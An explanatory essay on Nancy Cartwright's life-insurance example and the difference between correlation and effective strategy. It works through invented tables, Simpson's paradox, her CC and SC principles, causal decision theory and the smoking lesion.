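# Cartwright's life-insurance example: why a correlation is not yet an effective strategy

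## What is the life-insurance example, and what was it meant to show?

The life-insurance example illustrates the difference between a correlation and a means to an end. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright introduced it in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979), taking it from a letter an insurance company had sent her. People who held the company's life-insurance policy lived longer than average, but buying a policy would not make anyone live longer. Cartwright argued from such cases that correlations alone cannot distinguish actions that would achieve a goal from actions that would not, and concluded that the world must contain causal laws as well as statistical ones. The paper was an early part of a movement to make causation respectable again in philosophy, and it bears directly on the theory of rational choice. In *How To Do Things With Causes* (2009), Cartwright still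 accepted the conclusion but called her argument for it "badly flawed".

### The letter

TIAA-CREF, a company that provided insurance for college teachers, wrote to Cartwright that it would not be true to tell her that "if you own a TIAA life insurance policy you'll live longer". Its policyholders did, however, live longer on average than the customers of commercial insurers serving the general public. The company was trying to sell her a policy, and Cartwright later explained its pitch was that the insurance is cheap because college professors on the whole do not die young.

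TIAA was comparing two groups of insured people, but Cartwright's version is broader. She wrote that the probability of long life given a TIAA policy is "higher than otherwise", and "otherwise" includes everybody without the policy, even people with no life insurance. She also moved from the average length of life to the chance of a long one. The average can rise without that chance rising, for example if fewer people die in their thirties but the same share reach ninety.

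The letter supports neither step, but neither does much harm to Cartwright's argument. She needs only one case in which an outcome is more frequent among people who do a certain thing, even though doing it does not help cause the outcome. TIAA's narrower comparison is in one way the better illustration, because everybody in it has life insurance, so the longer lives can hardly come from having life insurance as such.

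### Correlation, common causes and screening off

The conditional probability P(long life | policy) is the probability of a long life among people who hold the policy. It equals the probability of having both the policy and a long life, divided by the probability of having the policy. Cartwright calls two features correlated when the conditional probability of one given the other differs from its unconditional probability. In the insurance example, P(long life | policy) > P(long life). This inequality holds exactly when P(long life | policy) > P(long life | no policy), so the correlation is positive whether one compares policyholders with everyone or only with non-holders.

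Correlation is symmetric. If policyholders are more likely than other people to live long, then long-lived people are more likely than others to have held the policy, so the correlation alone doesn't show which causes the other. Both may instead have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) illustrates this with a barometer. A drop in atmospheric pressure makes the mercury fall and, shortly afterwards, causes a storm. Falling mercury is good evidence of a storm, but keeping the mercury from falling would not prevent the storm.

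In 1979 Cartwright named no common cause for the long lives of TIAA's customers. In 2009 she offered two, basic good health and a healthy way of life. She said that both cause longevity and are correlated with being a college professor, but she left open why they are correlated with the job. The simplest way to picture the case is to imagine a single favourable health background that makes people more likely both to live long and to have a policy.

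The following table uses invented figures for 1,000 people, half of whom have the favourable background. The probability of a long life is 0.8 for people with that background and 0.4 for those without it. Sixty per cent of people with the background hold the policy, compared with 20 per cent of those without it.

| Health background | Policy? | People | Live long | Share who live long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
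| Favourable | Yes | 300 | 240 | 0.80 |
| Favourable | No | 200 | 160 | 0.80 |
| Unfavourable | Yes | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Unfavourable | No | 400 | 160 | 0.40 |
| Everyone | Yes | 400 | 280 | 0.70 |
| Everyone | No | 600 | 320 | 0.53 |

Of the 400 policyholders, 280 live long, so P(long life | policy) = 280/400 = 0.70. Of the 600 people without a policy, 320 live long, so P(long life | no policy) = 320/600, or about 0.53. The rate for the whole population is 0.60, so having a policy is correlated with long life. But among people with the favourable background the rate is 0.80 with or without a policy, and among the rest it is 0.40 either way. The 17-point gap arises entirely because three quarters of the policyholders have the favourable background, against a third of the non-holders. Someone with the unfavourable background who buys a policy still has a 0.40 chance of a long life.

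Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of physics, introduced the term "screening off" for this pattern in 1956. A factor screens off one variable from another when holding the factor fixed makes the correlation between them disappear. Here P(long life | policy and background) = P(long life | background) for every health background, so health background screens off the policy from long life. Atmospheric pressure likewise screens off the mercury from the storm.

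The overall correlation is still correct, and an insurer that sets its premiums by the figure of 0.70 will do well. Papineau (2025) argues more generally in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* that plain correlations are adequate for predicting what will follow an action and fail only as a guide to choosing an action.

Eagle (2023) points out in *Causal Fictionalism* that statistics alone can show some strategies to be useless. Wearing a tin-foil hat makes no difference to the probability that somebody will read one's mind, so it is not even correlated with the goal. His other example is closer to the life-insurance case. In Melanesia during the Second World War, airstrips were correlated with deliveries of clothing and medicine, and some islanders later built mock airstrips in the hope of receiving more, though Eagle warns that the real anthropology is more complicated. The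 correlation was strong and not accidental, but it came from a common cause, and the mock airstrips brought no deliveries.

### The dispute with Russell

Cartwright was mainly interested in what kinds of law there are. A law of association describes how often two features occur together, without implying that either produces the other. It may be universal, like the equation of classical mechanics that gives a particle of mass *m* under a force *f* the acceleration *f/m*, or probabilistic, like the laws of Mendelian genetics. A causal law is a general truth that one kind of thing causes another, such as that smoking causes lung cancer or that perspiration attracts wood ticks. Causal laws allow for exceptions in particular cases, so it can be true that aspirin relieves headaches even though some aspirins fail to.

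Cartwright was arguing against Bertrand Russell, whose *On the Notion of Cause* (1912) called for the "complete extrusion" of the word "cause" from philosophy. Russell wrote that the law of causality survives, like the monarchy, only because people wrongly suppose that it does no harm. In one of his arguments, a penny put in a slot machine brings out a ticket unless an earthquake upsets the machine first. To guarantee the ticket, the cause has to include the surroundings, but the more of them it includes, the less likely it is to occur again. Russell concluded that the maxim "same cause, same effect" is of no use to science.

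Russell thought that advanced sciences work differently. For bodies that attract one another by gravity there is "merely a formula", a set of equations from which one can calculate the bodies' positions at any time, given their positions and velocities at one instant. Because this works for earlier times as well as later ones, the future determines the past in the same sense that the past determines the future, and nothing in the equations deserves to be called a cause or an effect. Russell did accept that rough causal regularities are useful in daily life and in the early stages of a science.

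Cartwright found two claims in Russell's argument. The first is that laws of association are all the laws there are, and the second is that causal principles do not follow from them. Russell concluded that we should give up the idea of causes. Cartwright accepted the second claim but rejected the first. She argued that since we cannot do without causes, there must be more to the world than associations.

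The invented table helps explain why both of them accepted the second claim. Suppose the policy came with medical care good enough to improve people's health, and better health lengthened their lives. Health would then lie on the causal path from the policy to long life, and it would screen off one from the other just as it does when it is a common cause. Every number in the table could stay the same, yet buying the policy would now be an effective way to live longer. Papineau notes that when a third feature screens off a correlation between two others, several causal arrangements always remain possible. Correlations with further features may settle which is right, and for years he was among the philosophers who hoped to reduce causation to correlations in this way.

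Papineau has since given up that hope, partly because causal influences can cancel out. In a well-known example, birth-control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancies, which themselves raise the risk. If the two effects balanced exactly, the pills would influence thrombosis in two ways but have no correlation with it. An exact balance is very unlikely but possible, and a theory on which causation simply *is* a pattern of correlation has to treat it as impossible. This supports the claim that Russell and Cartwright shared. It gives less support to Cartwright's further conclusion, since Papineau now builds causation out of deterministic laws and facts about probabilistic independence, without separate causal laws.

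In 1979 even the shared claim contradicted the prevailing view. Cartwright recalled that when she started her career, a philosopher in the tradition of David Hume could believe only in regularities, so causation had to be some special sort of correlation.

### Why effectiveness has to be a fact

Cartwright bases her case that we cannot do without causes on the difference between effective and ineffective strategies. She calls a strategy effective, or good in a "pre-utility" sense, if it would in fact promote its goal, regardless of what the goal is worth or what the strategy costs. An effective strategy may therefore be foolish, because it is ruinously expensive or because the goal is a bad one. Buying a TIAA life-insurance policy may be very sensible for somebody with children and still be an ineffective strategy for living longer.

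Cartwright's second example comes from the building of a canal. The builders discovered that spraying oil on swamps was a good strategy for stopping the spread of malaria, and that burying contaminated blankets was useless. She says this was true whatever theories the builders held, however much they wanted to control the disease, and whatever the oil cost.

Cartwright got the history wrong. She has the French making the discovery in Nicaragua, but the canal was in Panama and the Americans introduced the oiling. *The Panama Canal*, an article by the CDC, the US public-health agency, describes the campaign that Colonel William Gorgas ran there from 1904. His department put oil on the edges of ponds and swamps it could not drain, to kill mosquito larvae. The French had not known that mosquitoes were a danger, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Fighting the Fever*, and the theory about contaminated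 bedding concerned yellow fever, not malaria. Malaria deaths among canal employees fell from 11.59 per 1,000 in November 1906 to 1.23 in December 1909, but these rates don't isolate the effect of the oil, because oiling was one of seven measures. The CDC ranks it third in importance, behind drainage and cutting brush.

The real history fits her point fairly well, though. The canal commission did not believe the mosquito theory, thought Gorgas was wasting time and money, and asked President Theodore Roosevelt to replace him. Roosevelt backed Gorgas, and the oil killed larvae regardless of what the commissioners believed.

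Cartwright needs the difference between effective and ineffective strategies to be objective. If "effective" only reflected our interests or favourite theories, Russell could say that the difference between the oil and the blankets lies in us and calls for no extra laws in nature. Cartwright allows that the company might be mistaken in the TIAA letter, and that buying the policy might lengthen life after all. Her point is that the company's claim is either true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics* counts hers as an influential argument that causal concepts are indispensable. Eagle agrees that people cannot decide what to do using the equations of physics alone, and that mosquito nets reduce malaria. But he explores treating causal talk as a useful fiction, because fundamental physics has no obvious place for causal relations. Someone who takes that view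 can accept Cartwright's examples without accepting her conclusion about the laws of nature.

The example was also aimed at decision theory, the study of rational choice. The custom at the time was to measure a strategy's effectiveness by the conditional probability of the goal given the strategy. By that measure, buying the policy in the invented table counts as an effective way to live longer, because 0.70 is greater than 0.60. Evidential decision theory holds that one should choose the act that would be the best news about outcomes, while causal decision theory holds that one should choose the act expected to bring about the best outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents the causal side's case that a good decision aims at a good outcome, not at evidence of one. Learning that a stranger holds a TIAA policy is good news about how long the stranger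 will live, but buying a policy to get that news would waste money.

A follower of Russell could still answer that we should replace a misleading correlation with a better one. The correlations within each health group, for example, correctly show whether buying the policy helps people live longer. Cartwright replied that many other ways of dividing people would give different correlations, so we need a reason to divide them by health. She argued that the right factors to divide by are those that cause long life.

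## How do causal laws separate effective strategies from ineffective ones?

The life-insurance example has a correlation but no causal influence. A cause can also be uncorrelated with its effect, or even correlated with it in the wrong direction. Cartwright looked for a rule that would handle both cases and concluded that nobody can state one without mentioning causes.

### A cause without a correlation

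Cartwright uses the example of smoking. Smoking causes heart disease, so we would expect smokers to have more of it than non-smokers. But suppose smokers also exercise far more than non-smokers, and exercise protects the heart more than smoking harms it. Smokers could then have the same rate of heart disease as non-smokers, or a lower one. The figures below are invented, like those for the insurance policy.

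| Exercise? | Smoke? | People | Heart disease | Share with heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 400 | 40 | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| No | No | 400 | 120 | 0.30 |
| Everyone | Yes | 500 | 80 | 0.16 |
| Everyone | No | 500 | 125 | 0.25 |

Smoking doubles the rate among people who exercise and raises it from 0.30 to 0.40 among people who don't. Yet the overall rate is lower for smokers (0.16) than for non-smokers (0.25), because four fifths of the smokers exercise and only one fifth of the non-smokers do. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

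In the same way, a stronger cause can hide a weaker one if it tends to be absent when the weaker one is present. Cartwright took an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Someone randomly picks either a piece of polonium, which has a 0.9 chance of producing a large number of clicks on a Geiger counter, or a piece of uranium, which has a 0.1 chance. The overall chance of many clicks is 0.5, so picking the uranium lowers it. But if the uranium is picked and the counter clicks many times, the uranium caused the clicks. Picking it lowers the probability only because the polonium is then absent.

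Cartwright thought that every known case of a cause failing to raise the probability of its effect worked like this, with the cause correlated with some other, more powerful causal factor. Her remedy was to compare only cases that are alike in all the other causal factors. She called the resulting principle CC:

C causes E if and only if P(E | C and K) > P(E | K) for every background situation K.

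Each K is a background situation, meaning one complete combination of the other factors that cause or prevent E. If there are *n* such factors, each either present or absent, there are 2ⁿ situations. The smoking table has two, exercising and not exercising. Smoking passes the test because the rate is higher for smokers than overall in both situations, at 0.10 versus 0.09 among exercisers and 0.40 versus 0.32 among the rest. Adding uranium passes too, because it raises the level of radioactivity whether or not polonium is present. Buying life insurance fails, because within each health group the chance of a long life is the same with or without a policy.

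CC also excludes from K any factor that C itself causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why, using the example of tar in the lungs. If smoking causes lung cancer only by depositing tar, then among people with the same amount of tar, smokers are no more likely than others to get cancer. Holding the tar fixed would make smoking look harmless. Cartwright admitted that this exclusion was too strong, because it leaves out a factor that C *can* cause even on occasions when something else caused it. She kept it because the only better method she could think of used facts about what caused what on particular occasions.

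CC does not define causation, because the word "causes" is needed to say what goes into K. It only limits which causal laws can hold together with a given set of correlations. Cartwright believed that no stronger connection could be drawn between causal laws and laws of association, and that two worlds could share all their laws of association but differ in their causal laws.

### From causes to strategies

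Somebody choosing a strategy may not know which background situation they are in, or the matter may not yet be settled. A person deciding whether to smoke may not have decided whether to exercise. For such cases Cartwright averaged over the possibilities. By her principle SC, S is an effective strategy for a goal G if and only if

Σ P(G | S and K) P(K) > Σ P(G | K) P(K),

where the sums run over every background situation that is still possible. If only one K is possible, SC simply compares P(G | S and K) with P(G | K).

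In the insurance table, half the population has the favourable health background, which makes the left-hand side 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60. The right-hand side is also 0.60, so buying the policy is not an effective way to live longer. In the smoking table, the left-hand side for heart disease is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25, and the right-hand side is 0.205. Smoking is therefore an effective strategy for getting heart disease, in Cartwright's sense of "effective", even though smokers in the table have a lower rate of it.

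The right-hand side of SC is always the ordinary probability of the goal. The left-hand side differs from the ordinary conditional probability only in its weights. P(G | S) equals Σ P(G | S and K) P(K | S), which weights each background situation by how common it is *among people who do S*. Three quarters of policyholders have the favourable background, so P(G | S) is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70. SC instead weights each situation by P(K), its share in the whole population, because buying a policy does not move anybody into the favourable group.

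If S is independent of the background factors, P(K | S) equals P(K) and the left-hand side of SC becomes P(G | S), so SC agrees with the customary measure. S would be independent of these factors if the company gave its policies away by lottery. About half the winners would have the favourable background and about 60 per cent would live long, so the misleading correlation would disappear.

CC and SC also fit together. According to CC, a cause raises the probability of its effect in every background situation. It must therefore also raise its average probability across those situations, so introducing a cause of one's goal is always an effective strategy. Cartwright valued this link. She also liked that SC contains only probabilities of actual events, which ordinary statistics can estimate, and not probabilities of what would happen if things were different.

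### Which factors belong in K?

The formula doesn't specify how to divide the population, and different divisions give different answers. If we don't divide the insurance table, SC gives the same wrong answer as the customary measure. If we divide it by health, the two sides are equal. Cartwright's main argument is that only one of these answers is true, so something must make one division the right one. She concluded that the right division includes all the other causal factors for the goal and nothing else, and that we therefore need causal laws to identify it.

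In the other story that fits the table, the policy improves people's health through medical care. Health is then an effect of the policy, so the clause in CC excludes it from K. With no other factors to hold fixed, the comparison in SC is between 0.70 and 0.60, and buying the policy is effective. Because both stories fit the same table, we need the causal facts to decide whether to divide by health.

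If K leaves out a causal factor such as exercise, smoking can look like a way to prevent heart disease. Cartwright argued that including an irrelevant factor is just as bad. Her example was a study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, by Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell. Berkeley admitted 44 per cent of 8,442 male applicants but only 35 per cent of 4,321 female applicants, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. (Cartwright at one point says, mistakenly, that men were rejected more often.) Yet when Bickel and his colleagues looked at the departments separately, few showed a significant bias, and about as many of those favoured women as favoured men. Women had tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to enter.

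The six largest majors show how this happened. Among their applicants, more than half of the men but only 7 per cent of the women chose the two majors that admitted over 60 per cent of applicants. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* recalculates the admission rates for the six majors by weighting each major by its total number of applicants, with the same weights for both sexes, and gets 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women. This is the same kind of averaging as in SC, with the majors as the background situations.

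Suppose the university had instead defended itself by pointing out that the gap disappears when applicants are divided by how well they roller-skate. Cartwright says nobody would accept this, even if the figures were correct. We accept the division by department because we already know that applying to an oversubscribed department causes rejection, and we have no reason to think skating ability does. If irrelevant divisions counted, we could refute almost any true causal law by finding a third variable with the right correlations.

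The Berkeley case is more complicated than Cartwright suggests. If being a woman leads people to apply to crowded departments, for example because of how schools steer girls, then the choice of department is an effect of sex. CC would then exclude it from K, and being a woman would count as a cause of rejection at Berkeley even if every admissions committee were fair. Whether the committees discriminated is a different question, and it makes sense to hold the department fixed when answering it. This complication supports her argument, because we cannot decide what to hold fixed without knowing what causes people to apply where they do.

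### Would the true probabilities change?

Cartwright considered an objection to the roller-skating case. In any finite set of data, some irrelevant variable will probably have the right correlations to reverse a result, but only by an accident of the sample. The objector says that once we have fixed all the real causes, dividing people further by an irrelevant factor would not change the *true* probabilities, so we don't need to keep irrelevant factors out.

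Cartwright replied that the objector has to explain what a true probability is and why irrelevant factors never affect it. Misleading correlations often pass any statistical test we would be willing to impose, and they can persist over time and across random samples. If we call them false only because they lead to wrong conclusions about causes, we have built causal facts into our notion of probability.

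This shifts the burden of proof without showing that the objector is wrong. Modern work on causal models starts from an assumption close to the objector's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on probabilistic causation calls the Markov condition. Under this condition, once a variable's direct causes are fixed, nothing except its own effects makes a difference to its probability. If that is right, adding roller-skating ability to a complete list of causes would do no harm.

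But the exception for effects gives Cartwright a better reply than the one she made. In Papineau's example, anxiety and body weight are unrelated but both raise blood pressure. Among people with the same high blood pressure, the anxious ones will tend to weigh less, since their anxiety already accounts for some of the pressure. Somebody who held blood pressure fixed might conclude that becoming anxious is an effective way to lose weight. This mistake would remain even in an infinite population. To avoid it, we have to know that blood pressure is an effect of weight and not one of its causes.

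Papineau also shows that Cartwright required K to include more causes than SC needs. A cause of the goal can distort the measured effect of an action only if it is correlated with the action. For example, K can safely omit a gene that affects how long people live if the gene is equally common among policyholders and non-policyholders of the same health. This matters in practice because nobody could list every cause of a long life.

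### Causes that do not affect everyone alike

The philosopher John Dupré raised a separate objection to CC's requirement that a cause raise the probability of its effect in *every* background situation. He first made this objection in 1984 and defended it in a later article in *Probabilistic Causality* (Dupré 1990). Suppose that smoking makes lung cancer twelve times as likely on average, but that a few people have a rare constitution, perhaps a gene, that makes smoking lower their risk. Under CC, it would then be false that smoking causes lung cancer. And since we could probably never rule out such people, we would have no good reason to believe that it does. If so, Dupré wrote, "the apologists for the tobacco industry have been vindicated by philosophy."

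He proposed that C causes E if it raises the probability of E on average, in a sample that represents the whole population:

Σ P(E | C and K) P(K) > Σ P(E | not-C and K) P(K).

This has the same form as SC, except that it compares doing C with not doing it. In effect, Dupré used Cartwright's test for a strategy as his definition of a cause. He defended the averaging by pointing to controlled experiments. To find out for certain whether smoking causes cancer, we would randomly divide infants into two groups and make one group smoke for life. Such an experiment would be monstrous, but it would give us the best possible evidence, and it would measure only an average.

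Eells defended the requirement in the 1987 article *Probabilistic Causality*. According to Dupré, Eells replied that causal claims always concern a particular population. On this view, smoking prevents cancer among people with the rare constitution, causes it among everybody else, and is a "mixed" factor in the population as a whole. Cartwright had dealt with interacting causes in a similar way. Swallowing an acid can kill, and so can swallowing an alkali, but swallowing both may do no harm, so she took the causal laws to be about acid without alkali and alkali without acid.

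Eells also argued that averaging has strange results. If smoking reduced heart attacks among people who exercise and increased them among people who don't, whether smoking causes heart attacks would depend on how many people exercise. Dupré accepted this, saw nothing odd in it, and thought Eells's view had worse consequences. Thirty-one relevant factors would give about two billion combinations, a number comparable to the human population, so many combinations would contain nobody and others a single person. If only combinations that actually occur mattered, the birth of one baby with an unusual constitution could make it false that smoking causes cancer.

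Twardy and Korb (2004), in *A Criterion of Probabilistic Causation*, objected to the requirement for a different reason, that it ignores the size of an effect. A treatment that raises one group's chance of survival by 300 per cent and another's by 5 per cent would satisfy the requirement, even though the difference matters a great deal. They preferred to make causal claims about one fully specified background at a time.

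The Stanford Encyclopedia regards the dispute between Dupré and Eells as mostly about how to use the word "cause", since they agree about which factors make a difference and to whom. That seems right, so the dispute does little damage to SC. A smoker who knows nothing about the rare gene should go by the average, on which smoking is dangerous. For someone who knows they have the gene, K is fixed and SC gives the opposite answer. But the objection does break the equivalence between causes and effective strategies, because if CC is correct, a strategy can be effective on average without being a cause of its goal.

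### Needing causal information and needing causal laws

Cartwright ended her paper by saying that the objectivity of strategies requires the objectivity of causal laws. This conflates two conclusions. One is that we need causal information to know which factors to hold fixed. The examples support this strongly, and Twardy and Korb credit Cartwright with clearly refuting the idea that causal claims reduce to claims about probability. The other is that causal laws are basic features of the world, which do not consist in anything else. This doesn't follow from the first. The temperature of a gas, for example, is an objective fact that an engineer may be unable to do without, but it still consists in the motion of molecules.

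Eagle accepts something close to the first conclusion and resists the second. He argues that physics alone cannot guide our choices, because it gives no assurance that nothing in the surroundings will interfere with a local action. He sees Cartwright's instruction to hold the other causes fixed as one way to provide that assurance. Information about which interferences are likely, or about what would happen if we acted differently, can provide similar assurance, although he allows that some of this information may also turn out to be causal.

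The philosopher of science Carl Hoefer replied in the tradition of Hume. In *Humean Effective Strategies*, Hoefer (2003) argued that we can make better sense of effective strategies through mechanisms than through causal laws and tests like CC. He drew on Cartwright's own later idea of a "nomological machine", a stable arrangement of parts that produces regular behaviour. On this approach, oiling a swamp works because of how the oil, the larvae and the disease are connected, and no basic causal law is needed to explain why. Hoefer is a Humean about chance in particular. In *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, Hoefer (2007) holds that the chances depend on the totality of events that actually happen, which does not commit him to a Humean view of laws or causation. His reply is promising as an account of how strategies work, but we normally describe a mechanism by saying what its parts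 do to one another, and a defender of Cartwright can ask whether we could describe it without causal terms.

Papineau's theory is a more direct challenge, because it sets out what causal facts might consist in. He starts from the success of statistical methods that infer causes from correlations, and asks what causation must be like for them to work. In his example, weight and anxiety both influence blood pressure. We can write this as

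H = aW + bA + e,

where H is blood pressure, W is weight, A is anxiety, *a* and *b* are constants, and *e* is a "noise term" that stands for all the other influences. Weight and anxiety have noise terms of their own. As algebra, the equations can be rearranged to make weight depend on blood pressure, so they don't by themselves show which is the cause. But in the original arrangement the noise terms are statistically independent of one another, and in the rearranged version they are not, because each new term is a mixture of the old ones. Papineau proposes that causes come before their effects in the arrangement whose noise terms are independent.

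This would explain why the methods work. If two quantities share no cause and neither influences the other, they depend on separate sets of independent noise terms, so they cannot be correlated. A correlation in such a system is therefore a sign of some causal connection. The theory also explains why an average like the one in SC is a good guide to action. Papineau shows that when the underlying laws are deterministic, the difference an action makes to the averaged probability of a result is the probability that the action will be decisive, producing a result that would not otherwise have occurred.

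On this theory, Cartwright is right that we must hold the other causes fixed, but we don't need separate causal laws to identify them. Papineau takes no position on what laws are, and says his account is compatible with a Humean view of them.

The theory assumes deterministic laws, so Papineau has to argue that an indeterministic world would usually behave as though it had them. He also concedes that one can contrive sets of equations that have independent noise terms but give the wrong causes. He hopes to exclude these by tightening the conditions, for instance by requiring that the equations be genuine laws and fit into larger systems of the same kind. If the conditions turned out to need causal notions, Cartwright's stronger conclusion might be right after all.

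## How does the example bear on causal decision theory and the smoking lesion?

When Cartwright published her paper in 1979, several philosophers were already building causation into the theory of rational choice. She came to the problem from the philosophy of science, but her insurance example has the same structure as the cases they were arguing about. It is a weaker objection to evidential decision theory than the best of those cases, because a person deciding whether to buy a policy usually knows a good deal about her own health.

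### From Newcomb's problem to Cartwright's test

The debate began with a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. You may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected you to take only that box, and nothing if he expected you to take both. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, works through a version in which the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Weighting the payoffs by their conditional probabilities gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Yet the $1,000,000 is either in the opaque box or not, and in both cases taking the transparent box too would make you $1,000 richer.

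Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, proposed a solution, which he had sent to Lewis in May 1972. He replaced the conditional probability of each outcome with the probability that the outcome *would* come about if one performed the act:

U(A) = P(A > S₁) U(S₁) + … + P(A > Sₙ) U(Sₙ),

where A > S means "if I did A, S would happen". Your choice cannot change what is in the box, so the probability that the million would be there if you took one box is the same as the probability that it would be there if you took both. Taking both boxes therefore comes out $1,000 ahead. Stalnaker wrote that an act can be evidence of a desirable state without contributing to it, and that "only an ostrich" would count this as a reason to perform the act.

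Gibbard and Harper distinguished an act's value as news from its usefulness in attaining the agent's goals in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a 1976 discussion paper published in a book in 1978. Cartwright credited them with the point that an act can make a goal more probable, in the sense of being good news about it, without helping to bring it about, and that such a correlation gives nobody a reason to act. She illustrated the point with the TIAA letter because a dispute with Richard Jeffrey, a leading evidential theorist, complicated their own examples.

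The insurance example was therefore not the origin of causal decision theory. Gibbard and Harper had described correlations due to a common cause, and Cartwright argued more generally that conditional probability is misleading whenever an act is correlated with other causes of the goal, whatever the reason for the correlation.

Cartwright also declined to use the probabilities of conditionals about what would happen if someone did S. She wrote that philosophers had only begun to explain what such probabilities mean and had no method for measuring them. Stalnaker's approach and her principle SC agree only if the probability that G would result from doing S equals P(G | S and K), where K is the full causal description of the situation. She proposed this equation as a test for any theory of such conditionals.

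Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* describes another difficulty. Suppose a bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you take it, you are certain to lose either $99 or $100. But there may be no fact about how the coin would land if you took the bet. In that case, neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true, so both get a probability of zero, and Stalnaker's formula gives the bet a value of zero despite the certain loss.

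### Cartwright, Skyrms and Lewis

The philosopher Brian Skyrms found a formula that does without these conditionals, and published it in *Causal Necessity* (1980). Cartwright had seen his work in manuscript and called SC "structurally identical" to his formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | Kᵢ and A) U(Cⱼ and Kᵢ and A).

Each Kᵢ fully specifies the factors the agent cannot influence, and each Cⱼ is a possible state of the factors she may influence. Suppose the agent cares only about a goal G, worth 1 if she attains it and 0 if she doesn't. The inner sum is then P(G | Kᵢ and A), and the whole formula becomes Σ P(G | A and K) P(K), which is the left-hand side of SC.

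Lewis (1981), in *Causal Decision Theory*, gave a version of his own and suggested that the rival versions had more in common than they seemed to. His formula is

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) U(Kᵢ and A),

where each Kᵢ is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. Lewis also had a hand in SC. Cartwright had first derived a longer formula by thinking about experiments, and she thanked him for showing that it was equivalent to the shorter one she printed.

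The three formulas are used to answer somewhat different questions. SC uses objective probabilities, fixed by the laws of association, while Skyrms and Lewis use the agent's degrees of belief. SC tests whether an act promotes a single goal, but the other two formulas include everything the agent cares about, including costs. Cartwright's K lists the other causes of the goal, and Skyrms's K similarly covers the causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence, whereas Lewis's K describes what depends on what.

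Adding utilities to the invented insurance table makes the practical difference clearer. Suppose a long life is worth 100, the premium costs 5, and the policy has no other benefit, such as a payment to one's children. The buyer does not know her health background and uses the table's frequencies as her degrees of belief.

| Rule | Buy | Don't buy | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.70 × 100 − 5 = 65 | 0.533 × 100 = 53.3 | Buy |
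| Causal | 0.60 × 100 − 5 = 55 | 0.60 × 100 = 60 | Don't buy |

The causal rule uses the average from SC, 0.60, for both choices, so the only effect of buying is to lose the premium.

Lewis's formula can also deal with uncertainty about the causes. The buyer might think there is some probability *p* that the policy lengthens life, because it comes with good medical care. If it does, buying is worth 65 and not buying 53.3, a gain of about 11.7. If health is only a common cause, buying loses 5. She should buy if *p* is more than 0.3. SC does not cover this case, because one has to know the causal laws to say what belongs in K.

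Causal decision theory supports Cartwright's claim that we need causal information to choose well, but it doesn't support or require her further claim that causal laws are basic. According to Gallow, the theory is "causal" because it tells agents to ignore what lies outside their causal influence, and its founders deliberately left open how to analyse influence. Lewis analysed it by asking what the chances would be if the agent acted differently. Skyrms expected that philosophers who hoped to reduce causation to something else would put their own analysis into the same formula.

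### The smoking lesion

The best-known case with the structure of the insurance example comes from a real scientific dispute. Around 1950 Austin Bradford Hill and his colleagues at the London School of Hygiene reported evidence that smoking was an important cause of lung cancer. Fisher (1958), one of the founders of modern statistics, was sceptical in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, and suggested that a person's genes might produce both a liking for tobacco and a susceptibility to cancer. Stolley (1991), in *When Genius Errs*, concluded that Fisher's analysis was flawed, and smoking does cause lung cancer. But decision theorists kept the genetic hypothesis as an imaginary case.

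Stalnaker's letter already contains a version of the smoking lesion. A man deciding whether to smoke thinks it just as likely that smoking causes cancer as that a genetic disposition to cancer goes along with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. In the later standard version, the agent knows that smoking is harmless and that a hidden condition produces the whole correlation between smoking and cancer.

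The word "lesion" seems newer than the case. Stalnaker wrote of a "genetic disposition", and Armendt's dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) refers to "Fisher's smoking gene problem". Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007) presents the case under the heading "The Smoking Lesion", and Ahmed's *Smokers and psychos* (2010) also uses that name.

The insurance example, the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem correspond as follows.

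| | Life insurance | Smoking lesion | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable hidden state | Good health background | No lesion | Million in the opaque box |
| Act correlated with that state | Buying the policy | Not smoking | Taking one box |
| What the act costs | The premium | The pleasure of smoking | $1,000 |
| Good outcome | Long life | No cancer | Getting the million |

We can therefore reuse the insurance figures unchanged. Of 400 people who abstain from smoking, 300 have no lesion, compared with 200 of 600 smokers. Seventy per cent of abstainers avoid cancer, against 53 per cent of smokers, but abstaining makes no difference among people with the lesion or among people without it. If giving up the pleasure of smoking lowers the value of abstaining by 5, the evidential rule again gives 65 for abstaining and 53.3 for smoking, so it recommends abstaining. The causal rule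 gives 55 for abstaining and 60 for smoking, so it recommends smoking.

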